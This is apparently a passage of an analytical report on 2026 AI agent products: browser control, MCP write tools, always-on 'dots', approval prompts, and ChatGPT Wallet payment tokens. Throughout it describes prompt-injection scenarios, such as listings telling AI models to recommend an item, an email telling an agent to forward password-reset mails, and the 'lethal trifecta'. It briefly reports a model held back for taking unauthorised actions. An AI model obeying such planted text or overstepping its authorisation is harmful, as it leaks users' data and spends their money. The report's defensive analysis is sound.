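OpenAI had returned to the user's browser in May 2026, while Atlas was still running. Neowin's *OpenAI Codex can now work directly in Chrome on macOS and Windows* reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could work across several Chrome tabs in the background. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes the extension as a tool for tasks that need the user's signed-in browser, on sites such as Gmail, LinkedIn and the sales database Salesforce. By August, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT could also work in the user's regular Chrome browser and fill in forms on signed-in sites.

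The update of 15 October 2026 made this available to more people. Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that ChatGPT's Chat mode could read across open tabs, while its Work mode could control them to send messages, fill in forms and download files. OpenAI said in a thread on X that the update was available on all plans, but Rijo found it unclear whether that included tab control. OpenAI's release notes for that day list new voices and a programme for academic laboratories, but not tab control.

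OpenAI's example prompts show how much private information such tasks can involve. In one, reproduced in *ChatGPT gets deeper Google Chrome integration including control over tabs* (Schoon, 2026), the user asks ChatGPT to fill in a new dentist's form and add the appointment to their work and personal calendars. In another, the user asks it to complete an event registration "and stop before submitting". This instruction is sensible, but the user has to remember to include it.

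The extension can do several things that OpenAI had barred Atlas's agent from doing. It can download files, use saved memories if the user has memory turned on, and read the browsing history, though only after asking each time. Chrome may require the user to let the extension read and change data on all websites, but ChatGPT's own settings narrow this access. By default, the extension asks before using each new site, and the user can allow the site for one chat, allow it permanently or refuse. OpenAI labels the setting that removes these questions "Elevated Risk".

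Those questions improve on logged-in mode in Atlas, where the closest equivalent was the site-by-site login control that Axios described. But ChatGPT can also operate a browser through Computer Use, a feature that clicks and types in desktop apps, and Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026) reports that the browser's site policies do not apply when it does.

The choice between signed-out and signed-in browsing has also become harder to see. In Atlas, the user could select logged-out mode. OpenAI now advises people to use the browser built into its desktop app for public pages, and the extension for tasks that need their Chrome accounts. The built-in browser keeps its own cookies, according to *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, so it is signed in only where the user has logged in there. Codex can switch between the two browsers as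 a task requires, so the agent may propose signed-in browsing and the user may see only a request to allow a site. The separation could work as well as logged-out mode if users chose the browser themselves.

### Wider and narrower access

The table gives the reasons OpenAI published for the main changes.

| Date | Change | Effect on access | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | Atlas's agent can use the user's signed-in session | Wider | The user's work, tools and context are already in the browser |
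| 21 October 2025 | Logged-out mode | Narrower, if the user selects it | Less access to sensitive data and less risk of actions in the user's name |
| 28 October 2025 | Separate clipboard for the agent | Narrower | None |
| 15 January 2026 | Atlas imports cookies from Chrome | Wider in logged-in mode | None |
| 7 May 2026 | Codex works in the user's Chrome | Wider, with approval for each new site | Some tasks need a signed-in browser |
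| 25 August 2026 | Cloud browser accepts logins | Wider, with approval for each new site | Users can hand off a task and step away |
| 15 October 2026 | ChatGPT's Work mode controls open Chrome tabs | Available to more people | To bring computer use to anyone who uses Chrome |

OpenAI justified wider access by describing what users could do with it. Those are good reasons to want the access, but they don't show that granting it had become safer. OpenAI came closest to showing this in the Atlas launch post, where it reported thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But it gave no attack success rate in the post, and it told users that the safeguards would not stop every attack.

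Still, protection has not steadily weakened. With its default settings, the Chrome extension probably gives a misled agent fewer ways to move between accounts than Atlas did in logged-in mode. But the extension works in a browser that people already use for most things, and Digital Matters reported that its store page showed 7 million users four days after the October update.

OpenAI relaxed the rule on saved passwords last. Since 2 December 2026, dots have been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved logins, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The user approves the login, and the model doesn't see the password if the user has the password manager 1Password fill it in. Atlas's agent could use sessions that were already open, but a dot can ask to open new ones. After the user agrees once, the dot stays signed in until the session expires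 or the user clears the cookies.

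## Write access through connectors, apps and always-on agents

A dot that has signed in to a website can make changes there by clicking and typing. Through a connected app, it can make the same changes with a tool call, without opening the page. OpenAI let its agents make changes through the browser before it let them do so through connectors. In January 2025, Operator could send an email if the user approved it, but six months later ChatGPT agent's connectors could still only fetch data.

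### From fetching to writing

OpenAI offered MCP tools to software developers before it offered them to ChatGPT users. In May 2025, it added MCP support to its Responses API, which lets other companies' programs use its models, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI adds powerful but dangerous support for MCP in ChatGPT dev mode*.

Developer mode brought write tools to ChatGPT itself that September. The Decoder's *OpenAI has launched Developer Mode for ChatGPT* reported that Plus and Pro subscribers could switch it on in the web version's advanced settings and connect MCP servers they chose. InfoQ (2025) described how ChatGPT could then update tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work, or write to a database.

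OpenAI's guide *ChatGPT Developer mode* calls the feature "powerful but dangerous" and says it is for developers who know how to configure and test apps safely. It warns of prompt injection, model mistakes that could destroy data, and malicious servers that try to steal information. At launch, users also had to confirm every write. But Plus subscribers who knew nothing about software could turn developer mode on as easily as programmers could. In meetpateltech's *ChatGPT Developer Mode*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Willison wrote "Wow this is dangerous" and doubted that people would pay much attention to the warnings. He was confident that most people experimenting with MCP didn't understand prompt injection, though he had no survey to support this. OpenAI has since added an "Elevated risk" label to *ChatGPT Developer mode*, similar to the one on the Chrome extension's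 most permissive setting.

At its DevDay developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI released a preview of the Apps SDK, a kit for building apps that people use inside a ChatGPT conversation (OpenAI, 2025). The kit was built on MCP, its first partners included Booking.com, Canva and Spotify, and OpenAI would also release a directory of apps (patmcguinness, *OpenAI Dev Day*). With developer mode, users had to find and connect a server themselves. A directory makes that much easier and lets OpenAI examine an app before users come across it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the broader aim as moving from systems people can ask anything to systems they can ask "to do anything" for them (VentureBeat, *OpenAI Dev Day 2025*, 2025).

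By December 2025 OpenAI was extending full MCP support, including write actions, to its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI's *Developer mode, apps and full MCP connectors in ChatGPT* described this as a beta whose permissions might change. Companies could test an MCP server privately, then publish it to their staff.

Workspace agents, which employees build for use at work, followed in 2026. Their write actions require human approval by default, but according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the agent's author can change that. A colleague of the person using an agent may therefore be the one who decides whether it needs approval.

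### How a write call works

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to mark a task as finished in a project tracker that it reaches through MCP.

1. ChatGPT requests a list of tools from the tracker's server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language, the fields that a call must contain, and sometimes labels, such as one marking the tool as read-only or destructive.
2. The model receives the list along with the user's request. It picks the tool for updating tasks and fills in the task's number and new status.
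3. ChatGPT's software, known in MCP as the client, determines whether to stop and ask the user. In developer mode it asked before every write, and the user could expand the request to see the data ChatGPT would send.
4. The server makes the change in the user's account and returns a result, which the model reads before choosing its next step.

The model can pick the wrong tool even without an attacker. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI advised telling the model which tools to avoid and what order to work in, such as reading a file before writing a modified version back. An attacker can also try to mislead the model through tool descriptions or results, because both are text from outside.

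The client often relies on a tool's labels to decide whether to ask the user for approval. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex can ask when a tool is labeled as having side effects, and always asks when a tool has a destructive label, even if it also has a read-only one. This is a sensible way to handle contradictory labels, but the server's developer writes them all. If a tool that deletes records has only a read-only label, whether by mistake or to deceive, the rule doesn't apply.

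A client can safely be more cautious with a tool labelled destructive, since a dishonest developer gains little by giving a harmless tool that label. Relaxing its checks because a tool is labelled read-only is safe only if someone has good reason to trust the server. Users who expand the request can see what ChatGPT will send, but they still have to trust the server to behave as described. Even a tool correctly labelled read-only may receive private data, for example in the search terms a user enters.

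### Dots

OpenAI introduced always-on agents called dots at DevDay on 29 September 2026. They were available to Pro and Business Premium subscribers, with a beta for organisations whose administrators enabled it. Each dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that users can also give it access to their laptop. OpenAI suggests using dots to schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, among other jobs, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

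When nobody is using a dot, it looks through the connected apps for ways to help. OpenAI calls this proactive research and limits it to read-only tools. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats OpenAI's example of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved it.

TechSpot reports that a dot can't send messages, change anything in a connected app or control a browser during this research. Any action that follows goes through a separate check, purchases need the user's approval, and users must change their own passwords. Users can also add their own rules about what a dot may do without asking.

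Separating research from action is an improvement on letting one agent read and write freely. A hostile email that the dot reads in the background can't make it send anything at that moment, but it can still influence what the dot proposes next. Suppose someone posing as the publication's new bookkeeper asks for copies of last year's invoices. The dot finds them, drafts a reply and asks for approval. The user did work for that publication, and the request looks much like the genuine one about the forgotten invoice. At that point, only the separate check, or the user noticing an unfamiliar address, can stop the invoices from being sent.

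OpenAI announced dots less than 24 hours after it had held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about how it behaved. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised actions. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so the delay isn't evidence that their model was unsafe, and OpenAI deserves some credit for postponing a release over this kind of risk. But persistence also makes an always-on agent useful, and OpenAI had just found that more of it could come with more unauthorised actions.

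Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said on 2 December that OpenAI had agreed to voluntary monitoring as dots reached users there. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* (2026) calls the scheme "lighter than it sounds" and notes that the regulator had used almost the same words about Meta's rival agent, Muse, eight days earlier.

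### Approving one action or a whole class

Before ChatGPT acts in a connected app, it may show the user a card describing the action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four possible responses: decline, allow the action once, allow it and future low-risk actions in the same account, or "Always allow". A setting for one account doesn't carry over to another account with the same app, so a user could set stricter permissions for a work email account than for a personal one.

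*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar choice in Codex, where a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. OpenAI's own staff also use Auto-review, in which a second agent receives the planned action and the recent context. This agent can approve low-risk actions by itself, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation.

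A user who approves a single action consents to particular content, such as a specific message to a specific person. Approving a whole class of actions saves a lot of clicking, but it means consenting to content that doesn't exist yet. This is safe to the extent that everything in the class is harmless, including anything an attacker might add to it.

A complaint on OpenAI's community forum, *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, shows why people want to approve a class of actions at once and why that class is hard to define. The user had ChatGPT maintain a list of planned work in Notion, a notes and database app. ChatGPT asked before every update, and the user approved every time. The user proposed several narrower permissions, such as one limited to selected databases or one that expired after 30 minutes, and wanted ChatGPT to keep asking before destructive actions.

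These are good suggestions, and the time limit in particular would stop an old approval from outlasting its purpose. But the fields ChatGPT was updating included related web addresses as well as sprint, status and estimates. Replacing a web address counts as non-destructive and is as easy to reverse as changing a status, yet it could send the user's colleagues to a fake login page before anyone noticed.

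### Do people read approval requests?

The best data on how people respond to approval requests come from coding agents, which ask for approval far more often than ChatGPT does in most uses. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code still asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and described approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, found a rate of 97.1% in a week of sessions with Amazon's coding agent.

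If 97% of requests are reasonable, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Their responses to dangerous requests would be a better test, but those requests are too rare in ordinary use to provide much evidence.

Anthropic compared human approval with auto mode and reported the result in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In auto mode, a classifier model judges whether each action is safe so that the user doesn't have to. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 describes the trial in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*. A research supplier recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding tasks. Midway through each session, the supplier replaced the text of one approval request with an obviously dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers stopped 143 of these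 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

The article also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers stopped six that auto mode had allowed. The other two numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People caught about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Having a person review every action after the classifier would have added very little protection in this trial.

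Anthropic seems to have had a commercial reason to make human review look bad, although Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) calls it the last company that would have one. Anthropic published the figure when it was about to make auto mode the default, and a poor human score supported that decision. The testers were also working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Still, the gap is so large that allowing for these objections would probably narrow it but not reverse it.

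Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. A model reviewed sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, looking for seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't clearly requested. It found them in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

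### Are fewer prompts safer?

AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) argues that agents should ask for approval less often, using dots as its example. The design consultancy treats a reviewer's attention as limited and would have agents ask only before actions that are both high-stakes and irreversible. An agent would carry out small reversible actions and offer an undo button, list the more important reversible ones in a digest, and follow a fixed rule for small irreversible ones.

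Anthropic's trial partly supports this. Testers became less attentive over a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after more than 50 requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. But even early on, they approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands, so asking less often isn't enough, and the remaining requests also have to be easier to judge.

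*Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that people read a plan more critically than a single command. But users often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger. A plan also comes too early to reveal most prompt injections. For example, a user approves "answer this morning's email" before the agent has opened the message containing the attack. The plan protects the user only if something stops the agent from departing from it.

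Someone or something also has to choose which requests reach the user, and few may. In a week of using Kiro's new review feature inside Amazon, permission rules settled about 70% of actions without a review. A model reviewed the rest. It handled about 97% of those without asking, blocked under 1%, and sent about 2% to the user, or about six in every thousand actions overall. If the model wrongly judges an action safe, even an attentive user never sees a request. Giri and Raina published no figure for how often this happens, but they recommend also using a sandbox, which limits what a command can reach.

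An attacker can also word commands to get past the reviewer. In Anthropic's trial, the supplier inserted obviously dangerous commands that weren't written to evade auto mode. Auto mode might block fewer than 89% of commands from an attacker who could keep trying.

ChatGPT's users might judge an agent's requests for approval better or worse than the testers did. "Send this email to Anna?" is easier to judge than a line of code, and a dot might ask three times in a day instead of fifty times in an afternoon. But a programmer knows what task the agent is working on, whereas a dot's user may be thinking about something else when the dot asks about a task it started itself.

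Many people also turn off approval requests if they get too many. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions began with approvals switched off entirely. As of June 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written their own rules allowing certain commands. Of those users, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run any code, which has almost the same effect. An agent that asks about everything can therefore leave a user with less protection than one that asks selectively.

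The same figures suggest that users may write overly broad rules for dots. Nearly half of these rule-writers had approved a class of actions with practically no limits, though most were programmers and presumably understood their tools. A user tired of a dot's approval requests may well do the same with email, and the separate check would then be the main safeguard against a misleading message causing the dot to use the "Send" tool.

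## Who completes a purchase, from user takeover to ChatGPT Wallet

ChatGPT Wallet doesn't yet let users approve a whole class of purchases, as they can with many write actions in connected apps. A dot can fill a basket and pay for it, but the user must still approve each order. A purchase has four steps: choosing the item, filling in the order, supplying payment, and approving the order. Looking at each step separately helps show how much of the process agents have taken over since Operator.

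### Who does what

| Act | Operator (January 2025) | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Instant Checkout (September 2025) | ChatGPT Wallet (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the item | User or agent, depending on the request | User or agent, which could also consult connected apps | User, from products ChatGPT showed | User or agent |
| Filling in the order | Agent | Agent | ChatGPT, through the merchant's server | Agent |
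| Supplying payment | User, in takeover mode | User, in takeover mode | ChatGPT, with a payment token | Agent, with a payment token from the card network |
| Approving | User | User | User, by pressing "Buy" and confirming | User, with a security check |

Operator and ChatGPT agent could do much of the shopping if the request was broad enough. Asked for running shoes under $100, either could pick a pair, enter the size and address, and stop at the payment page for the user to type a card number. If the user had logged in to a shop that already held their card, they didn't need to type the number, and the agent's request for confirmation was their last chance to stop the order.

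Instant Checkout gave the agent less to decide. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a shopper who asks for "gifts for a ceramics lover" and sees a selection of products. If a product supported Instant Checkout, the shopper could tap "Buy", confirm the order, delivery and payment details, and complete the purchase without leaving the chat. At launch, the feature handled one item at a time, from US sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy. Americans on ChatGPT's free plan could use it too, whereas Operator had started with Pro subscribers.

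ChatGPT still influenced the choice through its ranking. OpenAI said it did not favour Instant Checkout items in product results. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether each had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. Merchants paid OpenAI a fee on completed purchases, so it had a financial interest in counting Instant Checkout, although sparing shoppers a trip to another website was also a good reason to do so.

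People in the payments business often say that agents "initiate" purchases, which could mean that the agent suggested the purchase, decided to make it or sent the payment. In Instant Checkout, the shopper asked the question, picked the product and pressed the button, and the agent only sent the payment. Stripe, the payments company that built the system with OpenAI, used the word in this narrow sense when it said that its token let applications like ChatGPT "initiate a payment". The Stack's *OpenAI launches shopping inside ChatGPT* called the phrase "agentic commerce" premature because the shopper still chose and confirmed the purchase.

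"Agent-initiated purchase" is therefore a misleading name for Instant Checkout, which mainly changed how the payment reached the merchant. A dot comes closer to initiating a purchase in the ordinary sense, because it looks for ways to help without being asked. It might suggest replacing a printer cartridge before its owner notices the ink is low, but with Wallet, the owner still decides whether to buy one.

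### How the Agentic Commerce Protocol works

OpenAI and Stripe wrote the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the open standard behind Instant Checkout, so that an AI agent could place an order without clicking through a shop's website. Suppose a user wants to buy a teapot from a small pottery shop for $48, including tax and delivery.

The shop has already sent OpenAI a product feed, which OpenAI's *Key concepts* describes as a regularly refreshed file of descriptions, prices, stock levels, images and delivery options. ChatGPT uses the feed to show the teapot when the user asks for one.

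ChatGPT then opens a checkout session with the shop's server. According to OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, the session holds the item, delivery and payment details, and ChatGPT updates it as the user makes choices. If the user picks faster delivery, the server returns a new total and any messages or errors for ChatGPT to display. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Architecture* explains that the shop calculates the prices, taxes and delivery charges, so the model doesn't have to work out what the user owes.

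When the user presses "Buy", OpenAI sends the saved card details to the shop's payment provider together with an allowance, a set of conditions on how the shop may use them. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* lists six required fields. For the teapot, they might look like this:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `reason` | `one_time` | The shop may not reuse the token for another purchase |
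| `max_amount` | `4800` | The shop may charge at most 4,800 cents, or $48 |
| `currency` | `usd` | The limit is in US dollars |
| `merchant_id` | The pottery shop's identifier | No other seller may use the token |
| `checkout_session_id` | This order's identifier | The token belongs to this checkout |
| `expires_at` | 30 minutes later | The token stops working after that time |

The payment provider stores the card details and returns a token. OpenAI forwards the token to the shop with a request to complete the order. The shop can decline the order, or accept it and charge the $48 through its own provider. The shop also handles delivery, refunds and disputes, much as it would for an order on its own website.

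### What a $48 limit prevents

The shop's payment provider refuses the charge if the shop tries to take $480, or if an employee copies the token and tries to spend it at an electronics shop. Someone who steals the shop's records a month later finds an expired token instead of a card number. The shop also can't turn the sale into a monthly subscription.

These protections work even if the model fails, because the payment provider enforces the allowance outside ChatGPT. Hidden text on a web page can't make the provider accept a larger charge. Operator had no equivalent, so a user who typed a card number into a shop's payment page had to trust the shop with it, as in ordinary online shopping.

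But the allowance has no field for what the user wanted. If the user asked for a teapot that serves six and ChatGPT suggested one that serves two, the provider sees a valid charge of $48. The provider would also see a valid charge if the seller described a factory-made teapot as handmade, or took the money and sent nothing.

An attacker could use this gap by becoming the seller. Suppose someone lists a poor teapot for $48 and puts instructions in its description telling AI models to recommend it above all others. If the trick works and the user presses "Buy", OpenAI issues a token that names the attacker's shop as the permitted merchant. OpenAI restricted Instant Checkout to approved partners, which should have kept out the crudest frauds, but individual sellers write their own listings on Etsy.

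The token's limit is also set to the order total. If the basket contains ten teapots by mistake and the user approves without looking, OpenAI requests a token for $480. The token prevents the shop from charging more than the user approved, but the user has to notice that the amount is wrong.

OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* requires at least one fraud signal with each token request. The only type it defines is card testing, in which criminals try stolen card numbers to see which work. That check is sensible for a payment system, but it would not detect that an honest cardholder's agent had read a hostile listing.

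### The Visa agreement

OpenAI had already retired Instant Checkout, which worked only with merchants that had adopted the protocol, when Visa announced a broader arrangement on 10 June 2026. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reported that users would be able to link their Visa cards to ChatGPT, which could then buy from potentially any merchant that accepts Visa. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, gave the example of a customer who asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150, which it would then find and buy.

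Ortutay and Sweet wrote that Visa had enabled the chatbot to shop on its own. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* was more cautious, reporting that agents would "eventually" complete purchases without a manual checkout each time and that the two companies didn't yet know exactly what users would see. Its account was closer to the product OpenAI launched in November, which required approval for every purchase.

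Under the plan Axios described, users would set spending caps, merchant restrictions and rules about when the agent must ask for approval. Unlike in the teapot example, the user would set the cap before the agent reads any listings, so a hostile page couldn't raise it. But the cap would be much looser than the allowance in Instant Checkout, which matched one particular order. A $150 cap for headphones would allow a $149 pair that the user would never have chosen.

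Visa said it would handle fraud detection, refunds and disputes. Forestell said Visa would decide disputes by asking whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He acknowledged a new possibility, in which both did their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem".

Prompt injection could easily cause such a problem. For example, text hidden in a review could make a customer's agent order the wrong headphones, and the merchant would ship exactly what the agent ordered. Forestell said Visa was changing its tokens and data collection to prevent such problems. Better records would help Visa work out what had gone wrong, but they would probably do less to stop the agent from ordering the wrong headphones.

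### Buying with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It started with dots, for adult Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible US-issued cards. OpenAI also describes Wallet as a way for agents in ChatGPT Work and Codex to make purchases.

The user adds a card once, then reviews each order and approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. Each approval creates a record of what the user authorised, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The card network issues a token only after the user approves the order. The token has its own number, security code and expiry date, like an ordinary card. Inquisitr reports that each token is specific to one purchase.

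Because the token looks like a card, it works with shops' existing checkouts, although a shop's fraud filters may still refuse it (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*).

| | Instant Checkout | Visa agreement, as announced | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the token | The merchant's payment provider, such as Stripe | Visa | The card network |
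| Limits | One merchant, checkout session and maximum amount, with an expiry time | Caps and merchant restrictions that the user sets | One purchase |
| Where it works | Merchants that adopted the protocol | Potentially any merchant that accepts Visa | Existing checkouts, if the site and its fraud filters allow agents |
| Approval | Every purchase | According to the user's settings | Every purchase, with a security check |

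Wallet also hides the real card number from all merchants. Under the protocol behind Instant Checkout, OpenAI could send that number to the merchant's payment provider if the card network had not supplied a substitute. A few large merchants that met the card industry's strictest security rules could receive it themselves.

The security check may be Wallet's most important improvement. OpenAI relied on Operator's model to ask for approval, which it did not always do. With Wallet, the network issues no token until the user has passed the check. A hostile web page can't supply the user's fingerprint, even if it convinces a dot that the user has already agreed to an order.

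This protection applies only to purchases that go through Wallet. Many shops store their customers' cards, and since December a dot can sign in to websites with the user's saved logins, so it could presumably place an order with a stored card. Dots are supposed to ask before any purchase, but such an order wouldn't depend on the card network issuing a token after a security check.

Wallet probably also exposes the agent to more hostile text than Instant Checkout did. With Instant Checkout, ChatGPT placed orders by exchanging structured data with approved partners. A dot that buys from an ordinary shop has to use the shop's website, which can include reviews, advertisements and pop-up messages written by other people. Any of these could contain instructions to change the size, add a second item or choose a different seller.

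The user may catch such a change at the approval screen, but a fingerprint shows only who approved the order, not whether that person read it. OpenAI's description of the review mentions the items, total and card, but not the delivery details that its description of Instant Checkout included. The Wallet screen may well show the address too. If it doesn't, a misled dot could send the teapot the user ordered to the wrong address, and the user would have little chance of noticing.

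The record of authorisation could help either side in a dispute. The user can show what they ordered if the shop sends a different teapot, and the shop can show that the user approved the order if the dot chose the wrong one. OpenAI says Wallet preserves a card's existing protections for eligible disputes, and gives a defective item as an example. A dispute over a teapot that works but isn't the one the user wanted would be harder to settle.

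### Letting the agent buy without asking

OpenAI plans to let users delegate purchases within preset limits, without approving each one. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) reports that the company would add "enhanced safeguards" such as biometric checks and clear records of authorisation.

Forestell had described how users might come to let agents buy without checking with them. Visa expected that agents would at first ask users to approve most purchases. He asked his listeners to imagine approving a thousand of them, until the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" He presented this as a natural growth of trust. But approving a thousand honest orders teaches a user very little about how the agent behaves when a seller is trying to mislead it.

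Suppose a user lets a dot spend up to $60 per purchase on kitchen goods and $200 a month in total. An attacker writes a listing that tricks it into buying a worthless gadget for $55. The purchase satisfies every rule, and so do a second and a third, which bring the total to $165. The monthly limit blocks a fourth. The $60 limit alone would not stop repeated purchases. A biometric check at the beginning would prove that the user had set these rules, but the user would never have seen the gadget.

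Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, nevertheless thinks OpenAI should stop requiring users to approve each purchase. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues that an agent that must always ask is "a faster checkout button, not an agent". This seems too harsh. An agent that compares forty teapots, finds one in stock and fills in the forms saves its user an evening, even if the user spends ten seconds approving the order.

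Her account of what can go wrong is more persuasive. A user gives an agent $5,000 to plan a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment and each company delivered what the agent ordered, but the holiday is not what the user requested.

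Wagman proposes that users give agents instructions about their priorities as well as their budgets, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Software could enforce that rule fairly well if airlines label their fares accurately. "Somewhere near the beach" would be harder to enforce, because someone has to decide whether 40 minutes away counts, and that would probably be the model.

She also wants companies to decide in advance who pays when an agent spends within its limits but against its instructions. One option she suggests is to charge whichever party could have prevented the loss most cheaply. For prompt injection, that would often be the AI company, since the user can't see the hidden text and an honest merchant can't know why the agent placed the order. A marketplace that published the hostile listing might sometimes be better placed to catch it. This rule would give OpenAI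 a stronger reason to measure how often its agents buy the wrong thing.

Wagman's last concern is whose interests the agent serves. OpenAI isn't taking a share of Wallet purchases at launch, whereas Instant Checkout charged merchants 4%, according to Ortutay and Sweet. If OpenAI later brings back a fee while its agents choose products without approval, users will struggle to tell whether the agent picked a shop for their benefit or OpenAI's.

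### OpenAI's evidence

The system cards for Operator and ChatGPT agent reported tests of the models' behavior and discussed the danger of prompt injection. OpenAI justified its later payment products mainly by describing how they worked and how many people might want them.

For Instant Checkout, OpenAI pointed to more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users, many of whom were already looking for products. On trust, it claimed that users confirmed each step, that tokens worked only for specific amounts and merchants, and that merchants received only the information they needed. The claim about tokens is fairly well supported, because OpenAI published the specification and anyone can read which limits it requires. None of the claims concerned prompt injection, but this omission mattered less than it would for Wallet, because shoppers picked the product themselves and the agent had little freedom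 to buy something else.

Alongside the Visa announcement, Rubail Birwadker, the company's global head of growth, told Axios that what people learn from language models influences more than one in five transactions. If that is right, many people already trust chatbots to recommend products, and dishonest sellers have a good reason to try to manipulate the recommendations.

When it announced Wallet, OpenAI again cited its audience, now 1.2 billion people a week, and described the security check and tokens. Newsroom America's summary of the announcement reports no attack tests and doesn't mention prompt injection, and neither does Pogorelec's article, although she was writing for a security publication. OpenAI is working with four fraud-prevention companies, but one stated aim is to reduce unnecessary declines. If a dot were misled into placing an order, the order would still come from the real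 customer, with a valid token and a fresh fingerprint check, so a fraud system might have no reason to stop it.

The small launch is a sensible precaution. Luke Gebb, head of global innovation at American Express, told CNBC that it made sense to start in "a contained environment", according to Inquisitr. OpenAI said it would use this period to improve reliability with banks and payment networks. It should learn quickly which purchases fail, because a declined payment is obvious. A successful attack may be harder to notice because it can look like a normal sale, especially if the user approves it without knowing that the dot had found a better product.

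Before letting agents buy without asking, OpenAI could test for this by changing an item or seller on the approval screen and counting how many users notice, much as Anthropic's trial did with dangerous commands. If users catch most of the changes, removing approval would take away a valuable protection. If they catch few, approval already protects users less than the fingerprint check suggests, and OpenAI would need better evidence that its agents can resist hostile listings on their own.

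## Why private data, untrusted content and outbound channels are dangerous together

OpenAI has to run tests to learn how often a hostile listing tricks its agents. But anyone who knows what an agent can read and do can work out, without tests, what an attacker would gain by tricking it. Willison made the best-known argument of this kind in June 2025, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent.

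### The lethal trifecta

Willison's argument has four premises:

1. A language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions in the content it reads.
2. The agent reads content that an attacker can write, such as a web page or an incoming email.
3. The agent has access to private data.
4. The agent can send information to a place where the attacker can see it.

It follows that an attacker can write something that makes the agent find the private data and send it out.

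Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward any password-reset emails to a stranger. If the agent reads only messages from approved senders, it never receives the instruction. If the mailbox holds nothing private, the agent has nothing private to forward. If the agent has no way to send anything out, it may search for the reset emails, but the stranger never gets them. None of these protections requires the model to recognise the attack, so they also work against attacks with new wording.

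Willison listed more than a dozen products that had shown this weakness since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and, in February 2025, Operator. He wrote that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by closing the route the data left by.

Closing the outbound channel is often the easiest fix, but a company has to find every such channel. An agent can leak text by loading an image from a web address that includes it, or by giving the user a link to click. MCP adds more channels. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes, so a single connection supplied all three parts of the trifecta. A user who connects several servers can also combine all three parts from tools that are fairly harmless alone, and none of the vendors can prevent it.

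### Harm without theft, and the Rule of Two

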